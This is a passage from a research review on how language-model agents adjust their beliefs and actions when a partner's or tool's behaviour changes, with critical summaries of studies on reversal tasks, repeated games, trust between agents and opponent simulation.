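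Win-stay, lose-switch recovers from a reversal almost at once, but only because it switches after every loss, including those due to bad luck. Before and after the reversal, it picks the better option 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.68 points a trial, compared with 0.8 for always picking the better option. The benchmark still gives it a slightly better score, because the score depends on how closely the share of recent choices matches the payout probabilities. That share is off by about 0.13 on average for win-stay, lose-switch and by 0.2 for an agent that always picks the better option. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model weighed the evidence well.

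In a second task, the rewarded option changed every two trials, and no model learned the pattern. A win-stay, lose-switch strategy gets no reward on the first trial after each change and a reward on the second, so it does no better than guessing.

A third task, card sorting, showed more persistent errors. The models had to match cards by shape, colour or number, and the rule changed every 12 trials. Many models kept sorting by shape after the rule changed. Average accuracy fell from 80 per cent under the first rule, shape, to 44 per cent under colour and 26 per cent under number. The last figure is about the same as picking one of the four cards at random. When the rule returned to shape, accuracy rose to 76 per cent.

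People find card sorting hard too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people on a reworded version of the task, and most of the models did better. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So models can have trouble with rule changes and still handle them better than the average person.

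### Recovery after a single surprise

Some models can recover from a reversal after one surprise. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used four nonsense words, each with "left" or "right" as its correct response. Occasionally, all four correct responses swapped at once. A player who understands this can see one word change and reverse its responses to the other three, while a player who learns each word separately has to discover each change in turn.

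Zeng and Wang called a session "inference-present" if the player responded correctly to a second word more often than chance after seeing the first one change. In these sessions, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a swap and rose to about 80 per cent on the next, compared with more than 90 per cent for people. The jump is partly a result of selecting sessions for high accuracy on that next trial. Among the open base models, only 16.2 per cent of usable sessions qualified, and average accuracy on the trial was 45 per cent, slightly below chance. The share of qualifying sessions rose with model size, and proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally did better than open ones.

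The task also made it easier to infer a change than the slot machines in *Reflection-Bench* did:

| | Slot machines | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| Payout for the better choice | 80 per cent of the time | Every time |
| Changes in a session | One | 9 to 15 |
| After a change | The odds are reversed for the first time | One of two familiar sets of responses returns |
| Evidence from one surprise | 4 to 1 in favour of a change | Conclusive, once both sets are known |

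An ideal agent that assumes a change about once in 40 trials should wait for three losses in a row before giving up a slot machine that has been paying well. In the task with nonsense words, it should switch after one unexpected result. The open models had the further advantage that their prompts recorded the correct response after every trial, whatever the model had chosen, so their history was never full of their own mistakes.

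Run and Ding point out that old evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return. With the nonsense words, a model that kept only the last two trials could not recover the other three responses after seeing one change. It would need to have kept both sets of responses and identified which one now applied.

After Zeng and Wang trained the base models on other sequences from the same task, which included changes, the share of inference-present sessions rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent, and accuracy on the critical trial rose to 77 per cent. This supports the idea that agents revise faster if their training includes changes. The experiment proposed in the previous section would also need a second set of models, trained on similar sequences without changes, to separate learning about changes from learning the task.

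Training a language model on examples of change may not be enough to make it adapt to change. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a task with several reversals. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on slot machines whose payouts reversed once, after trial 50. After the reversal, its choices shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs they did not shift at all.

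### When a reliable tool stops working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models in a setting closer to ordinary agent work. The agent had three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, and only one group was reliable at a time. The reliable group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. The agent received no warning and had to infer any change from failed calls.

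When the reliable group changed to one that had never been reliable before, GPT-5.5 failed to call the new group in 13 per cent of turns, compared with 34 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 39 per cent for MiMo-V2.5 and 57 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But GPT-5.5 often completed the task by calling several groups at once, and in about half of these turns it called all three. It could therefore continue without deciding which group now worked, so anyone judging it only by completed tasks would overestimate how well it had identified the change.

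DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group early in a session. It did very well when that group was the reliable one, but often kept using the group even when it wasn't.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye measured how closely an agent followed the changes by multiplying together the shares of its calls that went to the reliable group after each change. On this measure, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, and both stopped leaving out newly reliable groups. The two weaker models barely improved. The stronger models could evidently follow the changes but didn't do so by default. The instruction suits tools that fail only when they have become unreliable. With a partner who sometimes makes mistakes, it would lead the agent to treat every mistake as a change in behaviour.

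### Learning more from good outcomes than from bad ones

Models may also revise at different speeds depending on whether the news is good or bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2, an early model, choose repeatedly between two slot machines. They then fitted a simple learning rule to its choices:

*new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)*

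The best fit had a learning rate of 0.86 when the outcome was better than expected and 0.08 when it was worse. Seven other models, including GPT-4, also showed a difference between the two rates.

With these rates, an agent could overestimate an unreliable partner indefinitely. Count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and start from an estimate of 0.9. Eight defections in a row bring the estimate below one half, and one cooperative move then takes it back above 0.9. If the partner now cooperates only one time in five, the estimate settles at an average of

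*0.2 × 0.86 ÷ (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.73*

More rounds would not correct the error. In a later experiment, the learning rate for good outcomes was 0.36, which would give an average of 0.53, still far above the true rate of 0.2.

When the prompt also showed what the unchosen machine would have paid, the model learned more about that machine from bad outcomes than from good ones. For both the chosen and unchosen machines, it gave more weight to evidence that it had chosen well. But when the prompt attributed a choice to someone else, the model learned equally from good and bad outcomes.

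Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks they had trained to earn as much as possible in these games, so the asymmetry may be a sensible strategy there. The odds on each machine were fixed, which makes sticking with a good choice less risky. It remained unclear whether the asymmetry persists where it does harm. The asymmetry also doesn't mean that models give losses little weight in general. In a card game studied by Li, Zhang and colleagues, four of the five models gave penalties more weight than people did.

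### Evidence from an opponent's actions

A partner's move may be harder to interpret than a coin flip. Heads is evidence that the coin favours heads, but a raise in poker suggests a strong hand only if the opponent tends to raise with strong hands, and some players bluff.

Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 estimates of hidden hands from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared each estimate with two calculations, one based only on the cards and the other based on the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's estimates were closer to the cards-only calculation, but only by 0.014 on a scale from 0 (identical forecasts) to 1. The model erred more clearly in giving weak hands a probability of 17 per cent when the correct figure was 66 per cent.

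The model's revisions were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the correct ones, with a correlation of about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, even though the estimates moved a great deal. Changing the model's memory would not solve this problem, because the model must first infer what each action implies before it can weigh old actions against new ones.

### How models can both forget and cling

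The findings on forgetting and on persistence are largely compatible because they come from different kinds of task. In the coin and die studies, models only made forecasts, and the prompt never included their earlier answers. In the slot-machine and tool tasks, the record also included the agent's own choices. A model that gives most weight to recent material and tends to continue patterns may repeat those choices, so it can appear to overweight old evidence when it is mostly copying its own recent behaviour.

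The asymmetry disappeared when Schubert and colleagues attributed the choices to someone else, which is the best evidence that a model's own choices matter. The user-type task in *BayesBench* counts against a strong version of this explanation, since larger models revised despite seeing their own earlier guesses. A direct test would give a model the same sequence of choices and outcomes twice, once as its own and once as another player's, and compare how quickly it revised after a change.

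The results on numbers apply only partly to partners. They show that even small language models can shift their forecasts within a few observations, so if an agent took dozens of rounds to adjust to a partner who now plainly defects every time, the delay would need another explanation. Models may still revise poorly with partners, because partners react to the agent and their moves can have several meanings.

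Hearing a partner's side of the story can also bias a model's judgment. In another *BayesBench* task, models judged who was at fault in 100 personal conflicts posted on Reddit. They received the facts either in neutral segments or in conversation with a simulation of the person who wrote the post. In conversation, they were less likely to find that person at fault. The bias was strongest early on, when the evidence was still ambiguous. As more facts emerged, it shrank in larger models but tended to persist in smaller ones.

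## Language models whose partner defects or changes strategy

Researchers have rarely changed a language model's partner partway through a game and counted the rounds until the model adjusted. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) did this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. Most other studies test something narrower, such as how a model reacts to a single defection or to a teammate's mistakes.

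### A new strategy in the middle of a game

Singh and colleagues had a model play against a partner that switched from one classical strategy to another mid-game. The model received the record of all earlier rounds, and the fixed-length games had 50 rounds. Ten people played the same kind of game for comparison. The researchers don't name the model or say in which round the partner switched.

| | Rounds to recover | Cooperative moves | Payoff |
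|---|---|---|---|
| Model, partner switches | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| Humans, partner switches | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Model, partner never switches | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| Humans, partner never switches | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |

These figures fit the abstract, in which Singh and colleagues write that models rival or surpass human adaptability. But in the introduction they write that models adapted more slowly than humans, and give a difference of 24.5 rounds. If the switch came halfway through a 50-round game, that would be nearly all of the remaining 25 rounds. They also write that humans cooperated more after the switch, but in their table the model has the higher cooperation rate.

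The payoffs can't be averages per round either. A player who cooperates in 81.4 per cent of rounds earns at most 3 points in those rounds and 5 in the others, so their average is at most 3.37, below 4.25.

Even if the figure of 3.7 is right, it is hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues counted a return to the level of cooperation before the switch as rapid recovery, and a continued fall as a sign of slow or ineffective adjustment. That makes sense if the new partner rewards cooperation. But if the new partner always defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1, so an agent that has adjusted well should stop cooperating and would never count as recovered.

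Suppose two agents each have a partner who switches to always defecting. The first agent cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds before the switch. Its cooperation drops to 70 per cent and returns to 90 per cent four rounds later, so by this measure it has recovered, but it now earns 0.1 points a round. The second agent plays tit-for-tat, so it defects from the second round after the switch and earns 1 point a round, but by this measure it never recovers. The model in the experiment behaved more like the first agent. After its partner switched from cooperating to defecting, its cooperation fell by about 20 per cent and then slowly rose again.

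The table includes recovery figures for games in which the partner never switched, and it is also unclear what recovery means in those games. The figures may show how long players took to settle into a game. If so, the model was 1.1 rounds faster than the humans even without a switch, which would account for most of its 1.7-round lead when the partner did switch.

### A single defection

A narrower test looks only at the round after a betrayal. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran five small open models through 30-round prisoner's dilemmas and calculated

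*drop = (cooperation rate after both players cooperated) − (cooperation rate after the agent cooperated and the partner defected)*

Tit-for-tat has a drop of 1, because it always cooperates after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A player who always cooperates has a drop of 0. A generous tit-for-tat player who forgives one defection in three has a drop of 0.67.

After a betrayal, cooperation fell by an average of 0.49 among the three reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. It rose by an average of 0.07 among the two instruction-tuned models. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell by 0.14, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.28. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and warn that it leaves a model open to exploitation.

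A low drop could also reflect patience, since an agent that waits for a second defection before reacting has a drop of 0 after the first. But patience can't explain Llama's negative figure, because a patient agent cooperates as often as before, not more often.

The partners in this test never changed strategy. Each chose its moves using fixed probabilities that depended on the previous round, set either to share the gains generously or to extort a larger share. Defections were therefore part of a partner's normal behaviour, and a model that reacted strongly to one might have mistaken it for a change in strategy. A better sign of learning is whether a model cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones over the whole game. Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model 33 points more, but the difference was only 2 points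 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which is also a reasoning model.

Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. They list a drop of 0.91 for reasoning models with the reminder and 0.49 without it. The difference may not be due to the reminder, because the first figure seems to come from Qwen3-8B alone and the second is an average of three models. They write that the reminder maintained a large drop, so Qwen probably reacted about as strongly without it. However, the gap between Qwen's treatment of generous and extortionate partners did grow with the reminder, from 53 to 80 points.

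Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested both a betrayal and an apology. Two agents running on Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. Each firm's profit was

*own quantity × (15 − total quantity)*

Each agent earns 25 if both produce 5, and neither can then gain by changing its quantity alone. If both produce only 3.75, each earns 28.1. The agents had reached 3.75 by round 5. In round 6 the researchers replaced one agent's move with 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The other agent raised its quantity to 5. The researchers then cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5 as a conciliatory gesture, and the other agent immediately returned to 3.75.

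The retaliation was cheap and well aimed. With the opponent at 5.625, producing 5 instead of 3.75 raised the agent's own profit from 21.1 to 21.9 and lowered the opponent's from 31.6 to 24.6. The action lag was at most one round in each direction. (Yao and colleagues list the betrayal and the retaliation under the same round, although the players are supposed to move simultaneously.)

However, they illustrate only one run, and the prompt may have suggested the response. In a related game, they told agents to match a cooperative opponent and to punish an exploitative one in the next round. If the Cournot agents had a similar instruction, their quick response shows mainly that the model could follow it. When told only to seek the highest total profit over many rounds, agents changed their quantities very slowly.

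### A teammate whose mistakes stay hidden

An agent in the prisoner's dilemma sees every move its partner makes, but in ordinary teamwork it may have to spend time or money to find out whether a partner's work is any good. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) presents a game in which checking a partner's work uses up resources.

Four agents have to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each can solve one part. For the other parts, an agent sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In every round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check a part by solving it, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees every agent still alive, and they keep their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

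The same model controlled agents A, B and C, while Chen scripted agent D's answers. A, B and C carried a running summary from one game to the next. Chen compared their checking with that of copies that had no memory of earlier games, to separate the effect of D's record from the model's general caution.

| Checks per game, whole team | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
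| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, mostly within a few games. The two smaller models changed much less.

The last column shows the average over the ten games after D's only mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often as it did without any memory of D, so ten correct answers in a row did not reduce its checking. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than their memoryless copies but more than they did with a flawless D. Chen says the same of Sonnet, but its average was no higher than with a flawless D. These averages come from ten runs with the early mistake and five with a flawless D, so small differences mean little.

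A mistake in the first game can only prevent trust from forming. To see how models withdraw trust, Chen had D answer correctly in the first three games, make mistakes in games 4 and 5, and then answer correctly until game 11. Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game in this condition and Sonnet averaged 2.9. These averages exclude the two games with mistakes but include the three before them, when the models were still getting to know D, so they show that checking rose but not exactly by how much.

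Most models had not returned to their low level of checking D by game 11. Four to six games after D's last mistake, Opus still aimed 39 per cent of its checks at D's part of the password, compared with 12 per cent when D was always right. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 92 and 14 per cent. The extra checking therefore usually lasted more than six games after the late failures and more than ten after the early one.

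This caution may be reasonable. If an agent estimates the chance of another mistake as (mistakes + 1) ÷ (games + 2), two mistakes in eleven games give 23 per cent. A volunteer with four coins who checks first is sure of keeping three. Without the check, it has a 77 per cent chance of keeping four, or 3.1 on average, so it loses little by continuing to check. After eleven games without a mistake, the estimate is 8 per cent and checking is clearly wasteful.

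The timing of the mistakes also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent, the same as without memory, when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. Part of the difference for Opus comes from how Chen averaged, because three of the nine games in the second average came before the second mistake. If Opus targeted D in those three games as much as it did after a single mistake, its share in the other six would be about 43 per cent, which is still below 53.

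An agent that only counted mistakes would treat the two schedules alike, and one with a forgetting factor would be more cautious after the later mistake. Two mistakes in a row suggest a lasting change more strongly than two separate ones, so an agent that expects partners to change should react more to the pair. But it should also relax quickly once D is reliable again, as the agent with a hazard rate did in the earlier example. Chen suggests that the models compress the record into a story, so that two adjacent failures become "D is unreliable". The running summary the models carried between games may have encouraged this.

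### Why less checking delays discovery

An agent that has stopped checking saves coins but gets less evidence that its partner has changed. In Chen's game, the agents find out that D gave a wrong answer only when someone checks D's part and gets a different result, or when a volunteer dies.

Multiplying the number of checks by the share aimed at D gives a rough estimate of how often the models checked D's part. Without memory, teams running on Opus checked it more than once per game, compared with about once in six games with a D who was always right. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from once in five games to about once in 17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped checking D's part altogether.

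In this game, a volunteer's death still exposes most mistakes quickly, but it doesn't show which part of the password was wrong. The delay can be much longer in work where nothing visibly fails. In the earlier example, CUSUM took about 4.4 rounds to detect the change. If it observed only one round in ten, it would take about 44. A long, reliable partnership can therefore delay revision even when the agent weighs its evidence perfectly, because the agent has stopped collecting new evidence.

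Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but had the lowest score in every condition, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition, though this may depend on D's failures being brief. In every schedule, D became reliable again within three games, which favours agents that check as little as possible. Chen did not test a D who became permanently unreliable.

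### Partners who move gradually

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied smaller adjustments in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* Pairs of agents looked for food at one of nine locations. Locations with more food carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent predicted its partner's choice and then made its own, and the pair went to the midpoint between their choices. All 800 agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared them with 764 people over 60 joint trials.

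People and agents compromised by about the same amount overall. But Okada and colleagues found that, from one trial to the next, people moved towards their partner by 0.37 locations for every location between them, while agents moved by 0.08. If the partner stayed put and nothing else affected their moves, a person would close half the gap in about 1.5 trials and an agent in about nine. People also responded to their partner's latest step, with a coefficient of −0.147. The agents' coefficient was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero.

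The nine-trial figure is only a rough guide to lag. Someone who strays from their usual location by chance tends to return on the next trial, which can look like an adjustment to the partner. If people's choices were more erratic than the agents', this would exaggerate the human figure. The assigned personalities may also have made the agents unusually steady. Still, the study shows that average behaviour is a poor measure of revision, because two groups can be about equally close to their partners even though only one responds much to what the partner has just done.

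Some partners change because they are learning about the agent. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50-round games of hide-and-seek, in which both players choose one of two places and the seeker wins if the choices match. Some opponents were programs that kept updating a belief about the model's next choice. The researchers knew that belief exactly, so they could check whether the model had worked it out.

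GPT-5.4 estimated its opponent's belief from recorded games with a mean squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. When the researchers gave it the correct belief, it made the best available choice 96 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent. The effect is large, although the comparison covers only 54 decisions from six games. GPT-5.4 could evidently act on a correct model of its partner but had trouble building one from the history of play.

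### Simulating an opponent from its past

One remedy is to give the task of modelling the partner to a separate copy of a language model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, tried this in repeated negotiations, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price. At each turn the agent does the following:

1. A second model reads the record of all earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and takes on its role.
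2. The agent thinks of several strategies, usually five, and drafts a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for every draft against the simulated opponent.
4. It sends the draft that led to the best result.

The idea comes from smooth fictitious play, which adds some randomness to the choices in fictitious play. It still relies on a plain average of the opponent's past behaviour, yet Liu and colleagues cite a guarantee that holds for any sequence of opponent strategies. It concerns regret, defined as

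*regret = score of the best single policy in hindsight − the agent's score*

Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent with a policy that never changes. Suppose an agent earns a point whenever it matches its partner's move, and the partner plays left for 50 rounds and then right for 50. Any fixed policy earns 50 points. An agent that starts with left and then predicts whichever move its partner has played more often will play left in every round, because right never catches up during the game. It also earns 50 points, so its regret is zero even though it never revised its choice. An agent that switched one round after its partner would earn 99.

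The regret calculation also treats the partner's moves as fixed. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects faces defection from the second round on. Defecting is the best reply to those moves, so the agent has no regret, even though it earns about 1 point a round and could have earned 3 by cooperating.

Liu and colleagues prove the guarantee for games with a fixed table of actions and payoffs, and use it as a guide for the language version. For negotiation, they prove that the agent's loss is at most the sum of the simulated opponent's errors over the remaining turns, where errors are measured against the real opponent's current behaviour. If the opponent has just switched and the simulation still reflects its old habits, the errors may be so large that the limit is of little use. But a language model doesn't have to weigh all past negotiations equally, so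 in practice the simulation might reflect a change sooner than an equally weighted average would.

The experiments don't show how quickly agents adjust to an abrupt change in strategy, because no opponent made one. The opponents were language models that kept a record of earlier negotiations and could adapt gradually. Over 20 negotiations, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did no better in the last five than in the first five, but agents improved over time when they simulated their opponent. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, simulating the opponent gave the largest gain of the five methods in 11 of 12 settings.

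### Tests with newer models

Newer models have mostly faced partners whose rules stay fixed. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), GPT-5.2 and three other models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed strategies. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's reasoning as it infers that its opponent always cooperates.

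*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes partners who change. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. In some scenarios, one of two partners may be replaced after the first decision, and in others a partner loses the help it has been getting. The prompt states the rules and probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 scenarios (97 per cent), and the other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent.

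They also gave the models 36 pairs of histories with the same earlier actions but different evidence about the partner or different rules for its behaviour. In all 36 pairs, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their choice when they should have. The new choice was sometimes too cautious. In one pair, the best response to a partner's failure was a contract that rewarded good performance, but Gemini and Sonnet already chose that contract after a success and chose an even more protective one after a failure.

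The models also took into account that one partner might be replaced. Before any replacement, they could pay to test either partner. Together they bought 108 tests that weren't worth the price, and 107 of these were of the partner who was certain to stay. The models seem to have recognised that evidence about the other partner could soon be out of date.

Some models were worse at learning from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more but showed which partner had succeeded. Sonnet 5 took the cheaper, less informative step in 14 of them. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart that offered the information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet bought the audit every time. An agent like this might miss a change in its partner's behaviour when the chance to detect it isn't labelled as a check.

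These results show that recent models can respond to a change within one decision when they know the rules, but not how long they would take to discover an unannounced change. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on longer sequences of tasks, such as a strategic game against opponents whose strategies the models have to discover. Some tasks change without warning. The researchers often saw models hold on to early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback, but they measured total reward and improvement with experience, not how many tasks a model needs to adjust.

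### The lag for each kind of change

| Change in the partner | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting switch of strategy | Rounds until cooperation recovers | 3.7, but recovery may be the wrong response |
| One defection, then a concession | The agent's next quantities | At most one round each way, in one run |
| Defections under a fixed rule | Fall in cooperation in the next round | 49 points for reasoning models, none on average for instruction-tuned ones |
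| One to three games of mistakes | Games until checking is low again | Usually more than six after late mistakes, more than ten after an early one |
| Small moves by a partner | Share of the gap closed per trial | About 8 per cent, compared with 37 for people |
| Replacement under known rules | Quality of three decisions | Often adjusted at once, sometimes too cautiously |

The evidence is strongest for partners who suddenly become less cooperative. Several models change their behaviour in the first round after a defection. But tit-for-tat does the same without any partner model, so this speed is not evidence that the models' predictions have changed. Models seem to respond more slowly when a partner's behaviour improves. In Chen's game, they relaxed within a few games with a partner who had never failed, but mostly took more than six or ten games to relax after a failure. The Cournot agent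 forgave at once, but its opponent had made an unusually generous concession, while Chen's D could only go back to doing its job. The length of the record may also matter. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B tried to restore cooperation when it saw only recent rounds, but refused when it saw 80.

Nobody has yet published a reliable lag in rounds for a named frontier model whose partner makes a lasting switch to a new strategy. Belief lag is unknown for every kind of change in the table, because none of these researchers asked a model for a forecast in each round after an unannounced switch. They also don't report a false alarm rate, so a model that defects one round after a real switch may also defect after every slip.

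## Early impressions that persist, and beliefs that do not reach action

An agent that keeps cooperating with a partner who has started defecting may still expect cooperation, or it may expect defection and cooperate anyway. Its action lag is long in both cases, but weighing evidence better would help only in the first. In the earlier example, where the belief lag was 4 rounds and the action lag was 12, outdated beliefs can explain only the first 4 rounds of the delay.

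### When a strong belief is justified

An agent is anchored if it gives early evidence too much weight. The right weight depends on what the agent assumes about its partner, so to detect anchoring, an experimenter has to work out what a perfect reasoner with the same assumptions would conclude.

The table compares the partner who cooperated in 45 of 50 rounds with a newer one who has cooperated in all of the first three. It gives the number of times in a row each must then defect to bring a Bayesian agent's forecast of cooperation below one half.

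| The agent's assumption | After 50 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's type never changes | 28 | 3 |
| A 2 per cent chance of a change in every round | 2 | 2 |

An agent that needs 28 defections to revise its view of a partner after 50 rounds of cooperation may be assuming that partners can't change. That assumption may be wrong, but the agent isn't anchored to its early impression. If it needs 28 defections after only three rounds of cooperation, it is anchored, unless it had a strong reason to trust this partner before the game began.

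Reordering the same moves gives a test that works even if the experimenter doesn't know how much the agent trusted its partner at the start. Take five cooperative moves and five defections, from a partner who ignores what the agent does. An agent that assumes a fixed type should forecast cooperation with probability 24 per cent, whatever the order. With a hazard rate of 2 per cent, the forecast should be 22 per cent if the cooperative moves came first and 87 per cent if they came last. Neither assumption justifies a higher forecast when the cooperative moves came first, so an agent that makes one is anchored. (The test fails with a reactive partner such as tit-for-tat, because the order of its moves then carries information.)

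### A right answer that the model talks itself out of

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, from November 2026, measures a model's belief about its partner after each sentence of its reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, related to DeepSeek-R1 but smaller, played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that moved at random. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after every sentence, asked it two multiple-choice questions (which type the opponent was and whether to cooperate or defect), and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

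Reasoning usually helped. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the model identified the strategy in 2 per cent of rounds before reasoning and 88 per cent afterwards. Against tit-for-tat, identification rose only from 49 to 51 per cent, and the probability of cooperating, the best move, fell from 71 to 35 per cent. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the correct one had appeared earlier in the reasoning. In one example, the model gave tit-for-tat high confidence for about 17 sentences, then returned to one of its own earlier defections and dropped the idea within another eight.

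The researchers describe this as premature commitment. As a game went on, the model wrote fewer sentences expressing confusion, and its confidence rose whether or not its belief was right. Once it had settled on a wrong belief, it rarely reconsidered. The evidence on confidence is mixed, because when the opponent was hard to identify, the model also spent more of its reasoning in later rounds on backtracking and rereading, which the researchers take as a sign of uncertainty.

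The model gave up its earlier answer, so the 94.6 per cent figure does not suggest anchoring. The model's belief about tit-for-tat typically settled only 88 per cent of the way through the reasoning. The 94.6 per cent figure is also less striking than it sounds, because the model had only five options, its probabilities could swing back and forth over dozens of sentences, and its guess before any reasoning was already right in about half of the tit-for-tat rounds.

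An impression from early in the game could hardly persist from round to round either, except through the moves it had led to, since the prompt listed only the last ten rounds. As mutual defections filled the ten-round record, the average probability the model gave tit-for-tat fell from 56 per cent in the first ten rounds to 43 per cent in the last ten. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, a triggered grim partner and always defect all fit the record equally well, because the model's own defections had removed the evidence it needed to tell them apart.

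The model could have recovered that evidence by cooperating once. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one, so endless mutual defection is worth 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3 points on average. Cooperating once loses only one point if the opponent always defects. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it restores mutual cooperation and raises the expected total to 0.7 × 3 ÷ 0.3 = 7 points. Cooperating once is therefore worthwhile if the model gives tit-for-tat more than about a 21 per cent chance.

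Wrong beliefs don't explain all of the defections. The model identified tit-for-tat in 51 per cent of rounds but cooperated with an average probability of 35 per cent. Even if it defected every time it misidentified its opponent, it must still have defected almost a third of the time when it identified its opponent correctly.

The opponents never changed strategy, so the study shows how a model forms a belief about a partner and how that belief goes wrong, but not how long the model takes to replace it. Larger models may behave differently.

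### Longer records and slower trust

*The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Each of seven models played copies of itself in four games of up to 500 rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds when it saw the last two and in 21 per cent when it saw the last 80. But the effect was least common in that game, where five of the seven models almost always cooperated if they could see at least one past round.

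The researchers then tested the effect of the record's length separately from that of its content. In the trust game, where one player gains only by relying on the other, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so a long prompt alone was not the problem.

An agent that gives every visible round equal weight would behave much the same way without being anchored. If its window holds 80 rounds, all defections, its partner has to cooperate 41 times in a row before most of the visible moves are cooperative. With a window of two rounds, two cooperative moves are enough. Anchoring would require the oldest rounds to count for more than the newest. Replacing the old rounds can't show that, because the change would affect any agent that gives them some weight. Reversing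 the order of the same 80 rounds would be a better test.

The agents' pessimism might also be accurate, since each one's partner was a copy with the same long record and the same reluctance to cooperate. To check this, the researchers paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout agent with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner, so accurate pessimism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

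Some of the effect may come from how models choose actions rather than what they expect. Several stronger models mentioned past defections in up to about 90 per cent of their reasoning and cooperated anyway. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on reasoning that considered the long-term benefits of cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 per cent, even though the training did not cover how to weigh old evidence. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate more.

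### Erasing the record

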